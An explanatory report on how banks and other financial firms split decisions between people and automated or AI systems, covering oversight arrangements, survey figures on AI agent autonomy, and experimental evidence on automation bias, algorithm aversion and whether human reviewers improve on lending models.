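# Dividing financial decisions between people and AI, and guarding against overreliance on AI outputs

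## What are the ways to share a financial decision between people and AI?

Banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers make very large numbers of decisions about other people's money, such as whether to grant a loan, let a card payment through, report a customer to the authorities or sell a bond. Software has helped make many of these decisions for decades. An *automated decision system* is any software that makes or recommends such a decision. The term covers software that calculates a credit score, a number that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. It also covers an *AI agent*, which plans and carries out several steps, such as making payments, with little or no prompting. A firm that uses an automated decision system must choose how much of the decision to leave to people. It has many options because a decision has several parts, and the firm can give each part to a person, to software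 or to both.

### One loan application

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Germany, follows a loan application through a bank. Front-desk staff take the application and help the customer avoid input errors. A credit bureau, an outside company such as Schufa that keeps records of people's debts, scores the customer on income, credit history, existing debts and repayment behaviour. The bank feeds the score into its own model, which calculates the risk of default and shows the result as a traffic light: green for approval, red for rejection and yellow for no clear recommendation. Yellow files go to a risk analyst, who examines the customer's finances and makes the final decision.

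Someone also had to decide where green ends. Suppose a bank earns €600 on a €10,000 loan that the customer repays and loses €6,000 on one that goes bad. If p is the probability of default, the bank breaks even on average where 600 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p, which puts p at about 9%. A cautious bank might end green at 6%, start red at 12% and send everything in between to an analyst. The model estimates p, and people set the cutoffs according to how much loss the bank will bear. Those cutoffs decide thousands of cases that no employee reviews.

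People can therefore take part at different stages of a lending decision. The front-desk clerk gathers facts, and a credit committee sets the cut-off. Some lenders could have an officer approve every case, including the green ones, though in HIIG's account the front desk sees the scores but has no authority where the signal is clear. Analysts handle the yellow cases. A portfolio manager watches totals, such as the weekly approval rate or the share of loans in arrears, and may notice a drift that isn't visible in any single case. Complaints staff hear appeals from applicants who think the bank got it wrong.

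The system does not always give exceptional cases a yellow light. One adviser told the HIIG researchers about parents on parental leave who he would never have expected to be offered a mortgage by the bank. He spoke to a caseworker, who found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. Their drop in income was temporary, but a rule based only on current income cannot distinguish a temporary drop from a lasting one.

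### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe these arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop" that runs from data to action:

- *Human in the loop*: a person must approve each output before it takes effect.
- *Human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Singapore's official papers say "over the loop".
- *Human out of the loop*: the system acts with no person watching individual decisions.

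One lender can have all of these at once. The yellow files have a human in the loop, while decisions on green and red files take effect automatically. If a manager watches those decisions go through and can halt approvals, they have a human on the loop; otherwise, no human oversees them. The phrase "on the loop" doesn't specify how closely the manager must watch, so a firm can use it for someone with a live alarm and a stop button or for someone who opens a dashboard once a month.

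British regulators have used a middle category that fits the traffic light well. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses "semi-autonomous" for systems that make a range of decisions on their own but are designed to bring in human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones.

### Rating each part of the decision separately

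Terms like "human in the loop" describe only the last part of a decision. A loan officer who signs off every application is in the loop, but if she sees only a score and a colour, software has already gathered and weighed the facts, and she has little information to base her own judgement on.

Research on aviation and control rooms offers an older scheme for dividing decisions between people and computers. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ladder of ten levels. At the bottom the computer gives no help. Further up it offers a set of options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level seven it acts and then informs the person. At level ten it decides and acts without regard to anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction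 with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A system can therefore be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another.

They meant the scheme as a design tool. The designer proposes a level of automation for each function and first considers how it would affect people's workload, understanding of the situation, and skills. The secondary tests are reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They chose this order because they observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

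Five common financial uses come out quite differently on this scheme. The placements are rough, since firms vary.

| Use | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | High, with some facts from applicant and clerk | High | High for clear cases, low for ambiguous ones | Medium to high |
| Card fraud | Full | Full | High: the system passes or blocks the payment | High |
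| Money-laundering alerts | High at first, then manual digging | Medium: software flags, an analyst interprets | Low, unless software closes the weakest alerts | Low: staff file the report |
| Trading | High | High | Low where a manager picks the trade, high where fixed rules do | High |
| Online investment advice | Medium: the client fills in a questionnaire | High | Medium: the client accepts or declines | High |

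Speed explains much of the card fraud row. The bank must answer while the customer waits at the till, so staff can't approve each payment. Instead, they set the blocking threshold beforehand and take the customer's phone call afterwards. Money-laundering work allows days for a decision and can lead to a report to the authorities about a named customer, which is a good reason to keep a person involved in the decision. With online advice, the person in the loop is often the client, who knows her own circumstances better than any adviser does but is usually the least able of anyone in the table to spot a bad portfolio.

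Trading software has long carried out orders by fixed rules, and firms are hesitant mainly about letting AI choose what to trade. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that autonomous use in trading remains limited. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网财经, 2026), a Chinese article relaying a Financial Times report, states that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

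### How much firms have automated so far

The newest official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the successor to the 2024 survey, which the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the main results. Of 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, against 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators caution that the mix of respondents and the survey's scope have changed. Some 105 firms answered the detailed questions about AI agents, and 80% of those have deployed agents. What the agents may do is more telling:

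| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. No more than 9% of firms were using agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers are more common, with 16% of firms using them now and 34% either using them or planning to in the coming year.

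The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but it measures something different from the 2026 figure, so the match doesn't show that nothing has changed. In 2024 the Bank of England counted uses of AI. It found that 55% involved some automated decision-making, 24% of those were semi-autonomous, and 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only their AI agents.

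Neither number measures the share of financial decisions that software makes alone, which is probably far higher, because a single card-fraud model counts as one use but may screen millions of payments. Much automated lending may not be counted as AI at all, since HIIG found that credit checks still run mostly on rigid if-then rules rather than adaptive AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, ran a wider survey for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and found that 57% of the financial firms that responded are at least piloting AI in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling.

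The British sample may not be typical. Participation was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) noted when the survey opened, and firms with good AI practices to report may have been more willing to take part. Even so, only around half of the firms that completed the full survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, according to DIGIT. Without monitoring, a human "on the loop" can provide little actual oversight. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material, meaning those where a failure would matter most. According to 凤凰网财经, just 24% of firms said they understand such third-party systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances.

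### What automation leaves for people to do

Automating the routine part of a job changes the rest of the job, usually for the worse. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation*, using industrial process plants and some examples from flight decks, where automatic control ran normal operation and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. She observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him from the system, but still leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These can amount to "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought for how he will manage them.

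One of those tasks is to take over when the automatic process misbehaves, which demands more skill than usual. Skill fades without use, so an operator who was once experienced may have lost that skill after years of only watching. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They can build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which later generations would not have.

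The operator's other task is to monitor the automatic system. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not fix this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that the plant's owners installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check it. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners had thought inadequate.

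Most of this also applies to lending. The traffic light removes the easy files and leaves the analyst with the yellow ones. Earlier analysts learned what an ordinary sound borrower looks like from hundreds of ordinary files, which a new recruit may never see. Feedback is also poorer than in a plant, because a loan can take years to go bad and the bank does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But a loan file can wait while the analyst thinks, so Bainbridge's concern about people having to take over suddenly with minimal information applies much more to payments and trading.

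She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if the plant could not allow that. A lender might similarly have analysts decide some green and red files without seeing the colour. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest spending on training, which is a problem for a firm that automated to save money.

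Financial firms have begun to worry about the same thing under a newer name, "collective forgetting", which Burges Salmon explains as people forgetting how to intervene manually in a crisis. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, firms, especially traditional institutions, were more concerned than regulators about this and the loss of human oversight (60% versus 42%).

### Four ways to rely on a system badly

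A *reviewer* is a person, such as a loan officer or fraud analyst, who checks, approves or overrides a system's output. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. A reviewer can make a mistake by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one.

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output, as when a loan officer approves an application that the model rates as safe, although a letter in the file shows that the applicant has just lost her job. *Underreliance* means rejecting a correct output, as when a fraud analyst releases a fraudulent payment that the system had blocked.

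Those terms describe what happened in a case, and two others describe habits of mind that can lead to it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated outputs and discount evidence against them. For example, an analyst reviewing money-laundering alerts might see a low risk rating and treat a string of odd cash deposits as harmless, when she would have asked questions about them without the rating. *Algorithm aversion* is distrust of a system that leads people to reject it even when it does better than they do. For example, an investor might drop an automated portfolio after one bad quarter and go back to picking shares himself, even though his own record is worse.

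It helps to distinguish a reviewer's habits from her mistakes. A reviewer with a strong automation bias will make no visible errors as long as the system is right, so a bank that looks only at outcomes will think she is careful. An override doesn't prove that a reviewer was thinking independently either, since aversion to the system also leads people to override it.

Both habits can have the same cause. Some of the bank employees whom the HIIG researchers interviewed did not know whether their lending system ran on fixed rules or on AI, or what its limits were. The researchers warn that such staff may either accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Telling these employees to override the system more often would not help. They still could not tell its errors from its correct answers, so they would reject more of both.

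## How strongly does automation bias affect financial decisions?

Experiments with finance professionals have found both overreliance and underreliance, but no single figure for automation bias. In a large European experiment, lending professionals mostly disregarded software that would have earned them more money, and several studies of auditors also suggest underreliance. But the lending software still made decisions less favorable to the groups it rated lower. In a German field experiment, bank customers followed AI-based advice more readily when they knew a banker had worked on it.

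### Why people accept wrong outputs

Checking takes attention, and a reviewer with a long queue has little to spare. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they separated complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting the advice without checking it independently), and explained both by how people allocate attention. Much of this behaviour is sensible. A loan officer whose system is right 98 times in 100 would waste most of her day if she rebuilt every case. But she also gives less attention to the two wrong outputs, because nothing identifies them in advance.

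People also accept an output because they think the system knows better than they do, which is one of the reasons Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that governments initiated after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In a bank, this belief is often correct on average, so it is hard for a reviewer to argue that the system is wrong in a particular case.

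Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. A bank that requires a written reason for every override, but none for an acceptance, also makes disagreeing with the AI take more effort than agreeing.

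Fear of blame can also lead people to follow AI outputs. If a loan goes bad, a loan officer who followed the score can point to it, while one who overrode it has to defend herself. This isn't really a bias, since she may suspect that the output is wrong and still let it through. But it fits the observation by Bengio and colleagues that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

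Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, according to the review of research on people in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit computer code. An *error of commission* means following incorrect advice, as when a loan officer rejects a sound borrower because the system shows a red light. An *error of omission* means missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a money-laundering analyst never opens an account because no alert came up. Omissions are harder for a bank to find because often there is no decision to review. They are also the main danger when a person is on the loop and acts only if something looks wrong. The lending and investment experiments below gave people advice on every case, so they can reveal errors of commission but hardly any errors of omission.

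### Measuring reliance

Suppose a system recommends approval or rejection on 100 loan files and gets 10 of them wrong. Three reviewers check its work:

| Reviewer | Files where she agrees with the system | Wrong outputs she catches | Right outputs she rejects | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides exactly the wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
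| Overrides ten files at random (on average) | 90 | 1 | 9 | 82 |

Two of these reviewers agree with the system 90% of the time, but one is perfect and the other does worse than having no reviewer at all. A bank can therefore learn very little from an agreement rate unless it also knows which outputs were wrong.

It also doesn't show whether the system changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers ask people for a judgement, show them the advice, then ask for a final judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people's reliance matches the quality of the advice, and 20 of them used this sequence.

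A hypothetical fourth reviewer works this way on the same 100 files and gets 80 right on her own. On the 90 files where the system is right, she first agrees with it on 74 and disagrees on 16. On the 10 where it is wrong, she first gets 6 right and makes the same mistake as the system on 4. After seeing the advice, she switches to the system's answer on 12 of the 16 files where only the system was right, which corrects her mistakes, but also on 3 of the 6 where only she was right, which introduces new ones.

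von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two ratios for such results, following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice. Here it is 12/16, or 75%.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was right holds out against wrong advice. Here it is 3/6, or 50%.

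An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. This reviewer accepts 7 of the 10 wrong outputs and rejects 4 of the 90 right ones, so she makes 89 correct decisions, nine more than she managed alone and one fewer than the system. Of the seven wrong outputs she accepts, three replaced a right answer of her own, and she would have got the other four wrong anyway. The bank loses money on all seven, but only those three are evidence that the advice misled her.

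Only 22 of the 100 files can be used to assess her reliance. On the other 78, her first judgement already matched the advice, and von Felten and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in such cases whether she relied on the system or on herself. Her self-reliance ratio is based on only six files. The bank would need her to judge about 1,700 files to get 100 of that kind.

Asking reviewers how much they trust the system takes less effort, but Raees and Papangelis argue that this does not measure whether they rely on the right outputs. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and only two used people with experience of the domain or of AI. The standard three-step method probably makes automation bias look weaker than it is on the job. It asks people to decide before they see a recommendation, which reduces overreliance according to *Trusting the Tool*, but in ordinary bank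 work the score is usually on the screen from the start.

### Why fraud and default distort reliance

Most payments are honest and most borrowers repay, so even a good detector produces many false alarms. Von Felten and colleagues give the classic example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease.

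The same arithmetic applies to a payment filter. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A filter with those error rates flags 80 of the frauds and 990 honest payments, so a flagged payment has an 80/(80 + 990), or about 7.5%, chance of being fraudulent. The analyst soon learns that most flags are false alarms. False alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid, and she may start to dismiss flags too quickly, including some of the 80 on actual frauds.

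The filter is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a payment. Only 20 of the 8,930 unflagged payments are fraudulent, so an analyst who assumes each one is legitimate is right 99.8% of the time. The same analyst can rely too little on the filter's flags and too much on the absence of a flag, and averaging the two would hide both errors. Overall accuracy can hide them too, since someone who declared all 10,000 payments legitimate would be 99% accurate and catch no fraud.

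Training data can make this worse. Fraud cases are scarce, so developers often add extra ones to the training data, and unless they correct for this, the model overestimates the likelihood of fraud. von Felten and colleagues tested a medical version of the problem. In their online study, 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from a tool trained either on balanced data or on data with too many dengue cases. The balanced tool improved people's ability to tell when to rely on it over time, while the skewed tool disrupted that ability. The skew also reinforced people's tendency to ignore how common each disease is. The study was small and its participants were lay people, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it would be among fraud analysts.

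### The Joint Research Centre's lending experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested professionals in an experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the full results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) and cover the same experiment in an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

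The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending part, each applicant borrowed 100 points, which an investment turned into 300, and then chose how much to repay. On average they repaid 108. For the hiring part, the applicants did timed sums. The researchers then trained software to predict who would repay or perform well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

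In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 human resources professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Chance decided whether each of them worked alone, with the fair AI or with the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grades for the individual characteristics. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Pay depended on how well a chosen applicant did. The bankers' results were as follows:

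| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points if they had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers who worked alone did no better than chance, and access to an AI did not help them. Across both professions, even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

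The 119.8-point figure probably makes the software look better than it is, since the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants and did not set aside a separate group to test it on. I would not read much into the exact figure, but a strong reluctance to follow the AI is hard to dispute.

Even so, the AI changed who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals slightly favoured women overall. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also shifted choices against Italians. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. The JRC's own summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024), the JRC's policy design unit, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

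Low average reliance on software does not protect against a biased model, because people's individual mistakes vary and partly cancel out, whereas the software's bias always runs in the same direction. A system that changes five decisions in a hundred may hardly affect a bank's profits, but if all five go against the same group, the bank has a discrimination problem.

Participants had little insight into how much they relied on the AI. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They thought they could judge individual circumstances better than software, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it.

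The experiment left out most of the pressures that produce automation bias. Participants had no queue to clear and no manager who would ask about an override, and agreeing with the AI took the same effort as disagreeing. The game was also unfamiliar to some participants, and they got no feedback on whether the AI had been right. The same professionals would probably follow a system more often in a busy branch where it had a good record.

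### Bank customers and the banker in the loop

Customers may also rely on AI advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* at a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers personal loans as an investment. They trained a model on more than a million past loans, and it predicted defaults with 73% accuracy in testing.

The study began with 27 of the bank's advisers. Each looked at ten loans, rated the risk on a seven-step scale and recommended for or against investing, then saw the AI's risk rating and decided again. The advisers moved towards the AI's assessments but did not always adopt them. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the AI alone.

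The researchers then approached customers in two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, decided once without advice, and then decided again with it. Chance determined whether the customer received:

- advice from the AI alone
- advice from a banker working with the AI
- that same joint advice, described as coming from a banker, with no mention of AI.

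On four of the loans, the AI and the banker with AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 79.2% of the time when customers knew a banker had been involved and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, Yang and colleagues estimated that the banker's involvement increased how often final decisions matched the advice by 15.5 percentage points, after adjusting for customers' first decisions and for differences in the advice. The effect was 21.3 points for riskier loans and could not be distinguished from zero for safer ones. Hiding the AI's part made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that customers valued having two advisers combined.

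In a follow-up online experiment, researchers told all 100 participants that the advice was right about 70% of the time, whoever gave it. The results pointed to emotional trust, with people feeling more comfortable when a human was involved rather than expecting better advice.

Customers benefited from their trust here, as those who knew of the banker's role earned an estimated 45% more than those advised by the AI alone. The direction of this estimate is more reliable than its size, because it uses a logarithmic scale, on which payoffs near zero count heavily. Three of the ten recommendations from each source were wrong, but the main results do not separate acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice, so they show greater reliance but do not establish greater overreliance. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could be worse off if the AI were unreliable, because they might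 trust advice that they would otherwise have discounted.

The groups were small, with 42 to 45 customers each, but the result is a problem for anyone who adds a person to an AI service as a safeguard. The banker made customers less guarded without making the advice measurably more accurate. If she had accepted a bad output, her involvement would have helped pass it on to them.

### Auditors who discount AI advice

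Auditors check companies' accounts, including difficult estimates such as how much a bank will lose on bad loans. They often ask a valuation specialist for a second opinion, and audit firms are building AI systems to provide one. If automation bias were universal, auditors would accept these systems' figures too easily.

Dennis, Joe and Ulla (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested for algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. They gave auditors evidence that contradicted a complex estimate, from either a human specialist or an AI system, and the results were consistent with algorithm aversion. This aversion could lead auditors to accept a company's overoptimistic figures because they discount an AI system's evidence against them.

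Auditors' tendency to discount AI-based advice may have less to do with computers than with how they feel about their own skills. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes two experiments in which auditors received good advice from a specialist who used AI. According to the researchers' own account, published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors who had first reflected on their weakest skills were significantly more likely to discount the advice. They also thought the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same in every condition. When auditors reflected on their strongest skills instead, the discounting disappeared, and in the second experiment they gave the advice more weight than auditors in a neutral condition did.

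The researchers call this self-protection. I find that plausible, but the advice in these experiments was good, so accepting more of it was always an improvement. The results don't show whether a confident auditor would also have accepted more bad advice.

How a system is described also affects how much auditors rely on it. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* compared algorithms that learn from new data with ones that stay fixed. Auditors relied more on the learning algorithms when the quantity was hard to predict, according to a summary by Gies Business (2025). In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) varied how specific the explanation was. When it was vaguer, auditors had less to think through, and their judgements showed signs of algorithm aversion.

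Experts in other fields also tend to be more averse to algorithms than people who know less about the domain, according to a literature summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). This may be partly justified, since experts have more knowledge of their own to draw on. But in the JRC experiment, the bankers preferred their own judgement even though it was no better than chance.

### What decides which error dominates

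A system's track record probably influences automation bias the most. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened résumés worse because they trusted a high-performing AI too much and stopped paying attention. Better systems make fewer mistakes, but reviewers become less likely to notice the ones that remain. For the same reason, the evidence on aversion may well understate how much bank employees trust AI now. The savings bank ran its field experiment in 2021 and the JRC tested its professionals in 2023, when far fewer bank employees used AI every day.

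People don't necessarily adjust once they have formed a habit. Bengio and colleagues report that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This failure isn't inevitable, since the article also mentions British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice.

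Reliance also depends on what the reviewer already thinks. The JRC's professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. A loan officer who doubts an applicant may accept a red light with hardly any checking, then examine the next one closely because she likes that applicant. Her average reliance could look reasonable even though she checks the system mainly when it disagrees with her.

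What employers punish and reward can affect which AI outputs their staff accept. A loan officer who has to answer for every bad loan has a reason to accept the AI's advice to reject an application and question its advice to approve one. If her bonus depends on how much she lends, she has a reason to do the reverse. A money-laundering analyst is more likely to get into trouble for failing to report a criminal than for reporting an innocent customer, so she may report whatever the system flags.

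### Written advice from language models

Most of these experiments used grades, risk ratings or estimates. A language model can instead write the whole credit memo or explain why an alert looks harmless, and this may change how people rely on it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. They do so even when the advice is wrong, and a reviewer who reads a well-argued memo first may find it hard to form an independent view of the file.

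Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions moved towards the ones in the model's suggestions. An analyst who uses a model to draft her report on a suspicious customer could be affected in the same way before she makes any decision that a bank would record as accepting or overriding an output.

That makes overreliance harder to measure, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues. The ratios above work only when the AI gives one recommendation that is either right or wrong. A three-page memo may contain forty statements, two of them false and one missing something important. A reviewer can correct one of the false statements, miss the other, and still reach the right decision.

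There is still little evidence on finance professionals who use these models. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automating part of an audit with generative AI will lower auditors' motivation and then the quality of their judgement on a later task, and they propose two experiments to test this.

### What carries over from medicine and aviation

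Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of pilots and doctors. Bengio and colleagues report that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people both overlooked problems that the system had not flagged and acted on its incorrect advice. *Trusting the Tool* summarises a review of clinical decision support, which found that wrong advice led to errors of commission, and that the presentation of the advice and the user's effort to verify it influenced the effect. These mechanisms should also apply in finance, because limited attention and the effort of checking affect fraud analysts as much as radiologists.

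Error rates from aviation and medicine probably don't carry over to finance, because they depend on how often the system is wrong, how easily users can check it and what happens to them if they miss something. A pilot's own life is at risk, while a loan officer may have changed jobs by the time a loan defaults. Doctors can often check a system's output by ordering another test. A bank can ask an applicant for more documents, but no document can establish whether the applicant will repay in four years' time.

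Lending also gives reviewers less feedback than medicine does. A missed tumour usually comes to light eventually, but a wrongly rejected loan rarely does, so a bank's reviewers can accept wrong rejections from an AI for years without learning of the mistakes. Card fraud is closer to medicine, since customers soon complain about blocked payments and charges they did not make.

Relying on AI may also weaken people's own skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Lenders would struggle to detect a similar decline that quickly, because most bad loans take longer than three months to become apparent.

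## Do human reviewers improve on a model's decisions?

In the lending evidence, human reviewers improved on a model's decisions mainly where they had information the model lacked. In the largest randomised comparison, software working alone earned more per loan than human underwriters. Where people adjusted a model's recommendations, they seem to have added a little value on average while making many individual decisions worse. Across experiments in many fields, people with AI usually do better than people without it, but they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

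### What a person can add

Lenders use the term *hard information* for facts that are easy to record in a database, such as income or missed payments. *Soft information* is harder to put into numbers. It includes an owner's explanation of a lawsuit, the state of a shop's stockroom, and news that the town's main employer is about to close.

The bank in the earlier example earns €600 on a good loan and loses €6,000 on a bad one, so it breaks even at a default risk of about 9%. Suppose its model puts a group of small businesses at 12% and rejects them all. If a visit would show that half of them are really at 4% and the other half at 20%, an officer who visits them all and approves only the 4% half earns the bank an average of €336 per loan, or €168 per visit. If a visit costs more than €168, the bank should accept the model's rejections. An officer who approves half the group on gut feeling,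 without visiting, loses the bank an average of €96 per applicant.

An officer who reads the same credit report as the model has no such advantage. She can still help if her mistakes differ from the model's and she can tell whether she or the model is right in a given case. Not every human reviewer has local knowledge, either. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications* describes research on American lenders that hire loan officers in low-wage areas to decide on applications from distant housing markets the officers know little about.

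Officers also need an incentive to use what they know. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers by the volume they lent. These officers made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They also gave more weight to hard information, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no different on paper.

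### Nobody sees whether a rejected borrower would have repaid

A bank learns whether a loan was a good idea only if it makes the loan:

| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recommends approval** | Bank sees whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |
| **Model recommends rejection** | Bank sees whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |

Overrides fall into two of these boxes, and the bank can check the results in only one. Suppose an officer rejects 100 applicants whom the model had passed. She saved the bank €72,000 if 20 of them would have defaulted, but cost it €33,600 if only four would have. The bank's accounts would be the same in both cases because it never made the loans.

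Approved loans pose a similar problem when the officer changes the terms. If she doubles the amount and the borrower defaults, nobody can know whether he would have repaid the smaller loan. Researchers therefore need to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the best way is to assign the decision-maker at random.

### Software alone against underwriters alone

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analyzes an experiment at one of the ten largest American car lenders. In 2013 the lender launched an automated underwriting system and ran it alongside its human underwriters. Each application had a 50% chance of going to either. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

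The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable. Their interest rates were about 0.44 percentage points higher, and their borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. These results are per loan, so they leave out any business the higher rates may have lost.

Incentives explain part of the gap. Lenders bid against each other for a dealer's loans, and this lender set stricter terms for loans above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters accepted riskier borrowers just below 125% and charged them less, presumably to win the business. Among loans just below that limit, the machine's had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

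The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than software on risky and complex ones. This goes against the common assumption that a bank should keep its staff for the hard cases.

Miao Liu's (2022) study of a small-business lender in China suggests why. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that a machine-learning model beat the loan officers because people struggle to process hard information. The officers used fewer facts, tended to combine them in simple linear ways, and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

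The machine's advantage may depend on the future resembling the past. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Because lenders did not assign applicants at random, she compared borrowers just above and just below certain credit scores at which lenders' use of automation jumped. Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults. These scores were fairly high, and Jansen and colleagues had also found little difference for such borrowers.

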